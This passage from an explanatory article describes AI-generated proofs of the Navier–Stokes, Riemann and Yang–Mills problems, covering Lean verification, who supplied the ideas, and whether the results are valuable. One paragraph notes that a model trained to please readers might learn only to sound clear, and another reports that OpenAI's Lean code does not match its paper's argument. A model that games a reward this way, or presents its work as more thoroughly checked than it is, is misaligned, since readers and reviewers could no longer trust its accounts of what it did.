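| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | 79 pages | None complete | A file of numerical data for a key step |

Clay won't consider any of them for the prize until two years after publication in a suitable journal, and then only if mathematicians generally accept the proof. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

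Lean lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Unlike the model whose work it checks, the kernel applies exact rules, so it can't accept a mistaken argument because it is fluent, as a language model acting as judge might.

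People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the library's statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

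The Navier–Stokes proof shows how narrow such a check is. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The 166-page paper may therefore contain an argument that no computer has checked.

### Who had the ideas?

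The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute's question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a swirl that narrows and speeds up without limit in a finite time, under a smooth outside force, which the institute's rules allow.

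About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. They wrote some 130 billion tokens, roughly a million pages for every page of the finished paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6–10 million.

OpenAI's staff made several important decisions during those 88 hours. They started on the Millennium problems because they had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. They asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged a variety of approaches. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved other agents to it. Later they had a program collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. In these ways,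 the staff supplied a practical answer to the sameness of language models.

Humans also devised the main strategy. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof relies heavily on work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built flows from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is well behaved and has a smooth force, but together the layers produce infinite speed. In their version, the combined force wasn't smooth enough for Clay's rules, and the machines found the missing step that made it smooth.

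The machines' proof can be creative even though it builds on earlier work. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002–03 by completing a programme that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had begun twenty years before, and few would call him uncreative. But the machines' proof is exploratory in Boden's sense, because the machines pushed an existing method further than its inventors had.

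The work on the Riemann hypothesis was more of a partnership. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. In his note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits that he hasn't mastered the parts Claude worked out. He works for the company that sells Claude, but the admission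 is hardly flattering to him, and it suggests that some of the essential ideas were not his.

Credit is harder to settle when a model may have seen unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the fluid equations with Alpöge, suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted, since the two had used its tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before it was public. When it announced the proof, it said that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. According to Hindustan Times, the company has since said that an internal investigation confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex, its coding tool, couldn't have influenced the system, even through training. In a similar dispute in biology, Anthropic said in September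 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A proof checker can't settle such disputes, because it verifies that a result is true without testing whether it is new.

### Correct, but is it valuable?

The Riemann proof establishes the many published theorems that assume the hypothesis is true. But mathematicians had mostly believed the hypothesis already, after computers had checked trillions of zeros, and they wanted a proof to explain why it was true.

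So far mathematicians don't have that understanding, for this problem or for Navier–Stokes. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from OpenAI's proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, but that it could help the field after serious rewriting. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes a talk in which Tao urged mathematicians to ask what their subject's goals and values are, not only how good AI will become.

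Poor readability is a fair complaint about the papers but a weaker one about the creativity behind them. Human proofs can be unreadable too, and experts took about three years to become confident in Perelman's. The companies trained their models to find proofs that a computer accepts, so it isn't surprising that the proofs are correct but unclear. Rewarding clarity in training might improve it, but no program can check clarity the way Lean checks correctness, and a model trained to please readers might learn only to sound clear.

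### Has a machine changed the rules of a field?

None of these results has clearly done so yet. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls OpenAI's proof a very important milestone but thinks it unlikely to change how physicists work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that the other half of the problem, showing that the theory contains no massless particles, is "pretty far off" because there is no comparable work to start from. If he is right, machines are much better at finishing human research programmes than at starting their own. A machine proof of that half within the next few years would be good evidence that he is wrong.

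In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain standard problems need exponentially many steps in the worst case. Computer scientists have used it to argue that faster methods for many other tasks can't exist, so they will have to look at those tasks again if the disproof holds up. The weaker claim that NP-hard problems have no fast general method could still be true. The disproof would overturn a widespread belief, but not quite in the way that dropping Euclid's assumption did, because the hypothesis was always a conjecture that somebody might refute by the ordinary rules of mathematics.

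People also take a long time to recognise a change of rules. Most mathematicians took decades to take non-Euclidean geometry seriously, so it is too early to judge results from 2026. The Riemann proof is the most likely place to find a new concept, since generations of mathematicians had failed with the old ones. Alpöge says his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Researchers have begun turning the code into shorter explanations, and they may find a powerful new idea in it or only a very long calculation.
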